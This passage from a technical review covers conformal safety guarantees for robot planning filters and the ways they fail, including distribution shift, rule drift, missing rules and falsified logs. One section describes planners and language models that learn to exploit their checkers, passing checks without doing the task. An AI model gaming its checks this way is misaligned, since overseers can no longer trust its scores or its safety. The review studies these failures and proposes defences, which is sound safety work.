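The method works because the new error is equally likely to take any place when ranked with the 99 old ones, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest of the 100. This holds even if the predictor is bad, though the margin will be larger. The old and new runs must be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable.

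A smaller failure probability requires more runs. A 95% margin requires at least 19 runs, and a 99.9% margin requires at least 999. With fewer runs, the position for the margin lies beyond the end of the list, so the margin is infinite and the filter rejects everything.

Lindemann and colleagues also give an indirect method, which calculates a margin for the state at each future time step and then takes the worst robustness within those margins. This method shows which part of a rule is at risk, but it must divide δ among the time steps. With 200 steps and δ = 5%, each step gets 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 past runs.

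They tested both methods on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 m for the next two seconds, using 5,680 runs to set the margins and 100 for testing. No test run passed the check and then broke the rule, and the direct method's error stayed within its margin in 96 runs. In a driving simulator, they tested only the direct method and had just 200 runs to set the margins. The rule limited how far a car could stray from the centre of its lane. One of the 100 test runs passed the check and then broke the rule when the controller imitated demonstrations, but none did when the controller was based on a learned barrier function. In both tests, people wrote the rules, and no filter acted on the check's results.

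Engineers do not need to retrain the predictor when a rule changes, which is convenient if they keep learning new rules. They do have to recalculate the direct method's margin, because it depends on the rule's robustness.

The 95% is also an average over possible sets of past runs. A set that happens to contain few large errors gives a margin that is too small. With 99 runs, a margin meant to hold 95% of the time will usually hold between about 90% and 98% of the time, depending on the set.

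Exchangeability can fail. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports a monitor for robot controllers whose signal was meant to exceed a threshold 10% of the time but exceeded it 39% of the time on another set of tasks. Acting on the monitor's output can also break exchangeability, because the robot then visits different states from those in the calibration runs. The paper therefore claims its guarantee only when the monitor only observes. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) adapts the method of Lindemann and colleagues to changed conditions.

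### Half of the accepted plans could be bad

The conformal margin limits errors among all proposed plans, but a robot carries out only the accepted ones. Suppose a planner proposes 1,000 plans, 50 of them have errors larger than the margin (δ = 5%), and the filter accepts 100. All 50 could be among those 100, so half of the accepted plans could violate the rule while the 95% guarantee still holds. In general, the share of bad plans among accepted ones is at most δ divided by the acceptance rate. If the filter accepts 5% of plans or fewer, the guarantee does not limit the share of bad plans among them.

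Under the method of Lindemann and colleagues, the probability that a run passes the check and then breaks the rule is guaranteed to be at most 5%. Their theorem is easy to misread as a conditional guarantee because it is worded as "the rule holds with 95% probability if the predicted robustness exceeds the margin", but they explain in a footnote that they use unconditional probabilities.

The problem occurs in real data. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an analysis of drug-discovery data in which over 30% of the apparently promising predictions were wrong, despite a nominal error rate of 1%. A planner can make the problem worse because it searches for plans that score well and so tends to find those whose safety the predictor overestimates.

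In *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, Chang and Ahmed (2026) address the planner's part of the problem by calculating errors only for the plan the planner selects, so the margin accounts for any optimism the selection causes. They used 150 recorded drives from the nuPlan collection to set the margin and another 150 to test it. For each drive, the planner chose one of 15 four-second plans. If the plan's predicted clearance from other road users exceeded the margin, the system certified the plan, meaning it expected no overlap.

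The method predicted clearance either by using a single forecast of how the others would move or by averaging the worst 10% of many forecasts. Both versions aimed for a margin that held 90% of the time.

| | Single forecast | Worst 10% of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1.43 m | 0.03 m |
| Drives in which the margin held | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Plans certified | 68.7% | 87.3% |
| Plans certified although the vehicles overlapped | 0.7% | 2.0% |

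The last row is a share of all 150 plans. Among certified plans, the rates are about 1 in 103 (1.0%) and 3 in 131 (2.3%). The guarantee alone would allow rates of up to 14.6% and 11.5% among certified plans. The rates for all plans and for certified plans differ little here because the system certified most plans.

Chang and Ahmed state that their guarantee does not apply to the certified plans as a group, or to each city separately. When they calculated the single-forecast margin by city, it ranged from 0.15 m in Pittsburgh to 2.70 m in Singapore. Each city had only 50 drives, so a few large errors determined each margin.

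Chang and Ahmed also let a clearance check replace the planner's choice in 50 simulated scenarios. The check kept the original plan 93.2% of the time, and overall collision results did not change. They claim no guarantee for this test because the check used a margin of zero instead of a calibrated one.

*What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026), on robots that plan new routes after damage, has the same limitation. Its bound is an average over all missions, including those the robot declined. The bound applies to the choice of route, not to the probability that the robot falls.

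### Controlling errors among accepted plans

The simplest solution is to count failures among accepted plans only. Engineers fix the acceptance rule, apply it to fresh plans, and use the accepted ones to calculate a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the share of accepted plans that are unsafe. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) uses this calculation to decide when a simple, readable model can replace a complex one. If none of 100 accepted plans is unsafe, that share is below 2.3% with 90% confidence. At the same confidence, the bound is 0.8% if none of 300 is unsafe and 15.0% if ten of 100 are.

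The stricter the filter, the more plans engineers need to generate. If it accepts one plan in ten, they need about 3,000 plans to get 300 accepted ones. The robot carries out the accepted plans, so engineers can see how they end. The first trials should still take place in a simulator or under supervision, since the error rate is not yet known.

*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) also checks the relevant group of plans, those the planner returned, and measures how often the real motion stays within the margin. It separately reports how often the planner found a plan at all, since a large margin can rule out every plan.

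*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) distinguishes two error measures that engineers could use for a filter. Suppose the filter accepts 100 of 1,000 plans and 20 of the accepted ones are bad. The marginal deployment risk is 2%, because it averages over all 1,000 plans and counts refused ones as harmless, while the selective deployment risk is 20%, because it averages over only the accepted plans. Bai and Jin recommend the marginal risk when total harm must stay within a fixed limit, and the selective risk when every accepted case should have a low risk.

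To control the marginal risk, the method uses past data to calculate a number E for each new case. E is never negative, and its product with the unknown loss averages at most 1. The method accepts a case only if E is at least 1/α, where α is the permitted risk. For an accepted case, αE is at least 1, so the loss is at most αE times the loss. The average loss over all cases, counting rejected cases as zero, is therefore at most α.

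Bai and Jin control the selective risk by evaluating a batch of cases together. This doesn't help a filter that receives one plan at a time, because the selective risk for a single plan is the loss if the filter accepts and zero if it refuses, which is the same as the marginal risk.

Jin and Ren's method does cover this case. It calculates the margin only from past cases that would also have been selected in the new case's place. Suppose engineers fix an acceptance threshold of 0.15 in advance, and 99 of 990 past plans pass it. They sort the errors of only those 99 plans. If the 95th smallest error is 0.25, then with 95% probability among accepted plans, actual robustness is at least the predicted value minus 0.25. For plan B, this lower limit is 0.05.

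An accepted plan with a predicted robustness of 0.20 has a lower limit of −0.05, so it may break the rule. Rejecting every plan with a negative lower limit leaves a smaller group of accepted plans, to which the 95% figure no longer applies. Setting the final acceptance rule before counting failures avoids this problem.

Other methods choose the acceptance threshold and control the error together. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) first decides which cases to accept and then how wide their range of predictions must be. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) searches a grid of thresholds and penalizes each refusal, to discourage meeting the error limit by refusing nearly everything. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses data from a controller known to be safe to calculate how far a new controller may depart from it. The guarantee applies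 to the resulting controller.

None of these methods guarantees safety in each particular situation. The error rate among accepted plans may be 1% overall but far higher at one blind corner. Jin and Ren note that no method can give such a guarantee with finite margins unless it makes assumptions about the data's distribution.

### Certifying only where inference is reliable

A filter can also restrict its guarantee to situations that it handles well. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) does this for a filter that uses a robot's beliefs about a person. In the test, a simulated car approaches someone crossing the road without knowing whether this is a pedestrian, who moves at up to 2 m/s along the road, or a Segway rider, who can reach 8 m/s. The car updates its beliefs as it watches, and once the probability of a Segway rider falls below 20%, the filter stops accounting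 for that possibility, so it can interfere less.

The filter is a neural network. Engineers specified the rules, which require the car to avoid a collision and stay on the road. The simulated person had learned to move in ways that confused the car. The car stayed safe in 94.3% of 1,000 trials and completed its task in 99.8%. With a filter that ignored the car's beliefs, it stayed safe in 77.7% and completed its task in 37.6%.

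To certify the filter, Hu drew 20,000 starting situations from the set that the filter classifies as safe, simulated ten seconds from each and counted failures. He then repeated this using only situations in which a separate program predicted that the car's inference would be correct. Both limits in the table hold with 99.999% confidence.

| | All situations the filter considers safe | Only those with trusted inference |
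|---|---|---|
| Failures in 20,000 runs | 438 | 107 |
| Failures in which the inference was wrong | 338 | 101 |
| Certified failure rate | below 2.66% | below 0.79% |

Wrong inference caused most of the difference. In the full set, 71% of the 475 runs with wrong inference ended in failure, compared with 0.5% of the other runs. Hu could also reduce failures by making the filter stricter everywhere, but that rejects many situations in which the car would have been safe. With a much stricter setting, the certified failure rate was still 1.3%, above the 0.79% for trusted situations.

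Because Hu draws the second set of runs only from trusted situations, the 0.79% applies only to situations that the filter accepts at the start of an encounter. The program that predicts whether inference will work rejected 4.67% of situations in a separate test. In those situations, the car needs a human driver or a more cautious filter. If that backup failed half the time, the overall failure rate could be about 3%, which is higher than the limit for the original filter without rejections.

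The 0.79% remains valid despite the program's mistakes, because the 20,000 runs include them. But the result depends on the simulated person. Hu assumes that this person follows one fixed strategy and that the filter's actions do not change the distribution of encounters. He expects less aggressive people to cause no more failures than the simulated person, but the certificate does not cover someone who finds a better way to confuse the car.

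## How the guarantees fail in operation

A filter can pass every test before release and become unsafe later, when an assumption behind its guarantee stops being true. Operating conditions may change, a hazard may appear that no rule covers, the planner may learn to exploit gaps in the filter, or someone may falsify the data. Researchers have measured the first two in simulation. Most of the evidence on the third comes from language models, and there is very little on the fourth.

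### New sites, loads and robots

A heavier load, a wet floor or a replacement robot can invalidate both the assumption that the robot moves as the model predicts and any safety margin that engineers calculated from past prediction errors. Suppose a margin of 0.15 covered 95% of past errors, and a heavier load makes every prediction 0.1 more optimistic. The margin now covers only runs whose error would have been 0.05 or less with the old load.

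*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* widens the margin to allow for a stated maximum shift. One way to measure the shift is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probability under the old conditions and its probability under the new ones. If this distance is at most 2%, an error limit that held in 97% of old runs will hold in at least 95% of new ones. For k past runs, a permitted failure probability δ and a maximum shift ε, the margin is therefore the error at position (k + 1)(1 − δ + ε), rounded up, when the past errors are sorted from smallest to largest. The table uses δ = 5%.

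| Maximum shift | Margin with 99 past runs | Fewest past runs for a finite margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95th smallest error | 19 |
| 2% | 97th smallest error | 33 |
| 4% | the largest error | 99 |
| 4.9% | infinite | 999 |
| 5% or more | infinite | no number is enough |

The last row is a hard limit because a shift of 5% could mean that a new kind of run makes up 5% of operation, and the old runs give no information about how large the errors on those runs might be.

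Small physical changes can use up this allowance. In one simulated test, a robot arm picked up a box from a random point in a 20 cm square and had to move it slowly near a human inspector. Moving the square by 1 cm along each axis produced an estimated shift of 5.1%, which would be too much for a 95% guarantee, though the target was 80%. In another test, increasing the noise in an F-16's altitude from a standard deviation of 3 feet to 3.5 produced an estimated shift of 14.2%. Only the widened margin reached the 80% target. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to drone swarms and reported an estimated shift of 17.2% when the drones' reference speed fell from 6 to 5.9. People wrote the rules in all these tests, and no filter acted on the results.

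Engineers have no good way to find the maximum shift in advance, because they cannot reliably convert "the load is 20% heavier" into a total variation distance without runs recorded under the new conditions. Both studies estimated the shift from hundreds of such runs, but a warehouse that already had that many could calculate an ordinary margin from them and would not need the robust version. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the maximum shift is often not known exactly beforehand, and both studies treat it as a tuning parameter. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies robust conformal prediction to planning, and its guarantee also covers only shifts within a stated radius.

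The calculation is more useful in reverse, for finding how large a shift the margin can cover. With 999 past runs and the largest error as the margin, a 95% guarantee still holds for any shift of up to 4.9%. The calculation does not predict whether the real shift will stay within that limit.

A wider margin also makes the robot stop or replan more often. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a monitor that finds the lowest robustness within the widened range of predictions and triggers a safety override if that value is negative. The more shift the engineer allows for, the more often the monitor will override safe runs.

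Another defence is to detect unfamiliar states and switch to a more cautious mode. A simple detector measures the distance from the current state to the nearest state in the log and raises an alarm if it exceeds the distance for 99% of ordinary states. Wan and colleagues describe robots that ask a person for help in unfamiliar states and filters that treat those states as something to avoid. However, if 50 carts each pass people 200 times a day and 1% of safe passes trigger an alarm, the warehouse has 100 false alarms a day.

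The detector also can't detect a change in something the robot doesn't measure. A wet floor may give the same sensor readings as a dry one, but the cart can compare its predicted and measured braking. If the predicted deceleration is 0.7 m/s² and the measured deceleration is only 0.5 m/s², the filter should use a longer braking distance in its calculations. A test stop away from people at the start of each shift would reveal the weaker braking before it endangered anyone. The test would take a few seconds per cart, but it would miss a puddle elsewhere in the building.

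### Rules that drift with each update

Learning from new logs can correct thresholds that no longer suit the robot, but each update may also loosen them to allow slightly worse behaviour. In the example using Jha and colleagues' smooth score, a highest recorded speed of 0.50 m/s gave a limit of about 0.65 m/s. If the planner then uses the full limit each time and nobody is hurt, the next three updates raise it to 0.80, 0.95 and 1.10 m/s, with each limit fitting a log that looks uneventful.

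A learner that always picks the tightest limit can instead make the limit stricter with each update. If the planner always stays 0.05 m/s below the current limit, four updates will reduce a limit of 0.50 m/s to 0.30 m/s. The cart becomes slower, although the danger has not changed.

These are calculations, and Wu and colleagues' test of rule updates was too small to show how often such drift happens.

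Updates can also void a margin's guarantee. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that new margins change how the robots behave, which may change the distribution of later errors. The paper treats this as another distribution shift that the margin has to cover. Some methods recalibrate continuously instead, but Wan and colleagues note that the guarantee of these methods holds only in the long run, so it is little help during the first week with a new rule.

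To limit drift, engineers can compare each new rule set with the first approved version as well as the latest one. They can also keep a fixed collection of encounters that people have judged safe or unsafe, and reject any update that accepts an unsafe encounter. Software could tighten a rule automatically but require a person's approval to loosen it. This slows updates and takes reviewers' time. The collection also needs maintenance, because an encounter that was unsafe with the old brakes may be safe with better ones.

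### Hazards that no rule mentions

The cart that carried long pipes could obey every rule and still hit someone, because none of its predicates described the load. The guarantee assumes that obeying the rules prevents the hazard, which was false here. A more accurate sensor or monitor would not help, because the error is in the specification. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which is about training language models, also distinguishes errors by the checker from errors in the specification, and says that a better judge fixes only the first.

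*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much unsafe behaviour a test of task success can miss. It checked simulated robot arms doing household tasks against 20 rules written in a version of LTL for finite traces. One rule forbids touching clean items after raw food until the robot has been sanitised. Another requires the arm to hold on to an object until it is fully inside a cabinet. The study tested seven large neural network controllers, each on one or both of two task collections, with 50 runs per task.

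On the 50 kitchen tasks of RoboCasa365, between 29% and 42% of each controller's runs broke at least one rule. On the 40 simpler tabletop tasks of LIBERO, between 3% and 27% did. These figures include runs that failed the task. For successful runs alone, Huang and colleagues report violations per triggered event, an occasion when a rule applies, such as the start of a grasp. Successful runs had 0.7 to 4.1 violations per 100 events, depending on the controller and task collection. Failed runs had 1.7 to 7 times the rate of successful ones.

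In some tasks, successful runs were less safe than average. When the robots plated or served food, successful runs had about 10 violations per 100 events, compared with about 6 for all runs. If engineers label every completed task as nominal data, a learner will treat these runs as examples of good behaviour.

Training that improved task success did not necessarily reduce the violation rate. Huang and colleagues compared three ways of training the same model. Task success ranged from 17.8% to 54.7%, but violations stayed between 4.9 and 5.5 per 100 events. The more successful versions had fewer unstable grasps (down from 4.4 to 2.5 per 100 events) but more often failed to get food or objects into the intended container (up from 3.8 to 8.2). The most successful version still broke a rule in 35.5% of its runs.

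Task success is an unreliable measure of safety, though the two sometimes improve together. In tests of this kind on LIBERO, the more successful controllers had clearly lower violation rates. On RoboCasa365 the trend went the other way, but with only five controllers it was not statistically significant. Wan and colleagues conclude from these results that policies which complete more tasks are not safer, which is too broad given the LIBERO results.

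The tests also depend on which rules people thought to write. In an audit of the monitor, a reviewer confirmed all 81 violations it reported in human demonstrations, but checked only 19 cases in which it reported none. The audit could not reveal a hazard that no rule covered.

A broader vocabulary reduces the number of missing rules. Huang and colleagues built a catalogue of 262 kinds of object and fixture with 60 properties, such as "raw" and "fragile". A rule about raw food then applies to a new kind of meat once someone tags it as raw. The catalogue takes work to maintain. The tests also took object positions and contacts directly from the simulator, whereas a real robot would have to recognise raw meat with its cameras and could misidentify it.

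Engineers can also look for harm without using the rules. *MANIGUARD* (2026) describes OopsieVerse, a set of tests that uses damage signals from a simulator. If a simulated plate breaks in a run that violated no rule, a rule is missing or too weak. This method only catches the kinds of damage that the simulator models, so it moves part of the problem from the rules to the simulator. Reports of injuries and near misses can reveal other gaps, but only after something has gone wrong.

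### Planners that learn to pass the filter

The filter would block every unsafe plan if every premise held exactly, but real filters have gaps. A planner that searches for high scores can turn a rare gap into a frequent failure. Suppose one in every 1,000 plans is unsafe but gets a very high robustness score. A planner that proposes one plan at a time will get such a plan through about once in 1,000 attempts. A planner that generates 1,000 independent plans and picks the one with the highest score has a 63% chance of generating at least one such unsafe plan, and if it does, it will probably choose one.

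Training can have the same effect without an explicit search. If a cart's planner is rewarded for fast deliveries and penalised for refused plans, it may learn to pass people at full speed from 2.05 m away, which satisfies the 2 m rule. If the previous planner rarely passed at that distance, the old logs would not have shown that 2 m was too short. The new behaviour also breaks exchangeability, so margins calculated from the old planner's errors no longer apply.

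Wan and colleagues distinguish uses of a checker by whether a search could find and exploit its errors. Average accuracy may be enough for sorting a fixed set of demonstrations. They require a filter that runs on the robot to have no exploitable region of wrong scores, because even one can lead to damaged hardware.

Evidence that models learn to exploit their checkers comes mainly from language models. In one case, models trained against a check of the final answer learned to satisfy the check without doing the task. In another, a weak checker's scores showed improvements that an independent panel did not confirm, and the gap between the two assessments widened as training continued. Wan and colleagues call research on this problem for learned checkers in robotics largely undeveloped, and there is no shared test yet of how easily a planner can exploit such checkers. The mechanism should apply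 to robots too, but the language-model results don't show how fast it would happen or how much harm it would cause.

Training with a filter can also help a controller learn. Wan and colleagues describe work by Thumm and Althoff in which a safety layer stopped a simulated arm before a person could come within its reach. Collisions no longer cut training short, and the controller learned better. The layer checked whether the arm could stop in time, which is harder to exploit than a score based on past behaviour.

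Wan and colleagues propose detecting gaming with a panel of checkers that the planner never trained against. Engineers score the planner before and after training, once with the original checker and once with the panel, and divide the gain under the panel by the gain under the original checker. If average robustness rises by 0.20 under the original checker and by 0.05 under the panel, the ratio is 0.25, so only a quarter of the improvement appears under the panel. A negative ratio means the score fell under the panel while it rose under the original checker. The ratio is unreliable when the gain under the original checker is small.

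They have not yet run this test on robots. The test requires several checkers whose errors differ, since checkers that all use the same 2 m rule will approve the same bad plans. Engineers must also keep the checkers' scores out of training, or the planner will start to exploit these checkers as well.

A less demanding precaution is to stop training the planner before calibrating the filter, and to recalibrate with a new set of runs after every change to the planner. Engineers can also have the filter return a simple refusal instead of a robustness score, which gives the planner less information to exploit but makes it harder to repair a good plan that narrowly failed.

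### False records and false readings

False records can loosen a learned threshold, so the rules may no longer exclude the hazard. False sensor readings can push the estimation error past its assumed limit, so the monitor judges a situation that does not exist. The closest test described so far is by Baert and colleagues, who found that the learned forbidden region became much less accurate when 30% of the agents ignored the constraint. Those agents were not trying to mislead the learner, so carefully chosen false records might do similar damage in smaller numbers.

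**Signed logs.** The robot can digitally sign each record using a secret key in protected hardware. If someone changes the record later, the signature no longer matches. Including a fingerprint of the previous record in each new one also reveals deletions from the middle of the log. Engineers have to protect and replace the keys. A signature shows only where a record came from, so if the sensor was wrong, the robot signs the wrong value.

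**Outlier-resistant fitting.** A learner can set the speed limit from a percentile instead of the highest recorded speed. With 200 runs labelled safe, the 95th percentile is the 190th smallest peak speed. Up to ten false records cannot push this limit above the highest genuine speed, but 11 can. If all the records are genuine, the limit may reject up to ten safe runs, or 5%. Engineers can also cap how many records the learner uses from any one cart or site.

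The learner should not discard unsafe examples just because they are unusual, since real accidents are unusual too. It can require several independent records to loosen a rule but only one to tighten it. A single false report of danger could then make the filter too strict, so someone still has to investigate reports that have a large effect.

If two independent sensors, such as a camera and a laser scanner, both measure the distance to a person, the filter can use the smaller reading and slow the cart when the readings differ by more than the sensors' known errors. The second sensor adds hardware cost and false alarms. If each sensor wrongly reports someone nearby in 1% of passes and their errors are independent, the cart slows needlessly in about 2% of passes. The second sensor adds little protection if it shares the first one's software, power supply or blind spot.

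**Fixed outer limits.** Engineers can restrict the learner to speed limits of at most 0.6 m/s and slow zones of at least 1.5 m, whatever the logs contain. A separate program checks new rules against these bounds before loading them, and nobody can change the bounds through the learning system. This also keeps gradual drift within the bounds. But people have to choose the bounds by hand, and a bound that is safe in every permitted situation will be too cautious in some of them.

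A speed limit that applies near people works only if the cart detects them. The cart therefore also needs a limit that doesn't use the distance sensor, such as a maximum speed of 1.2 m/s in the motor controller. With this limit, the cart takes about 83 seconds to travel an empty 100 m aisle, instead of 67 seconds at 1.5 m/s. But neither a false record nor a false distance reading can make it exceed 1.2 m/s, as long as the motor controller and its own speed measurement work.
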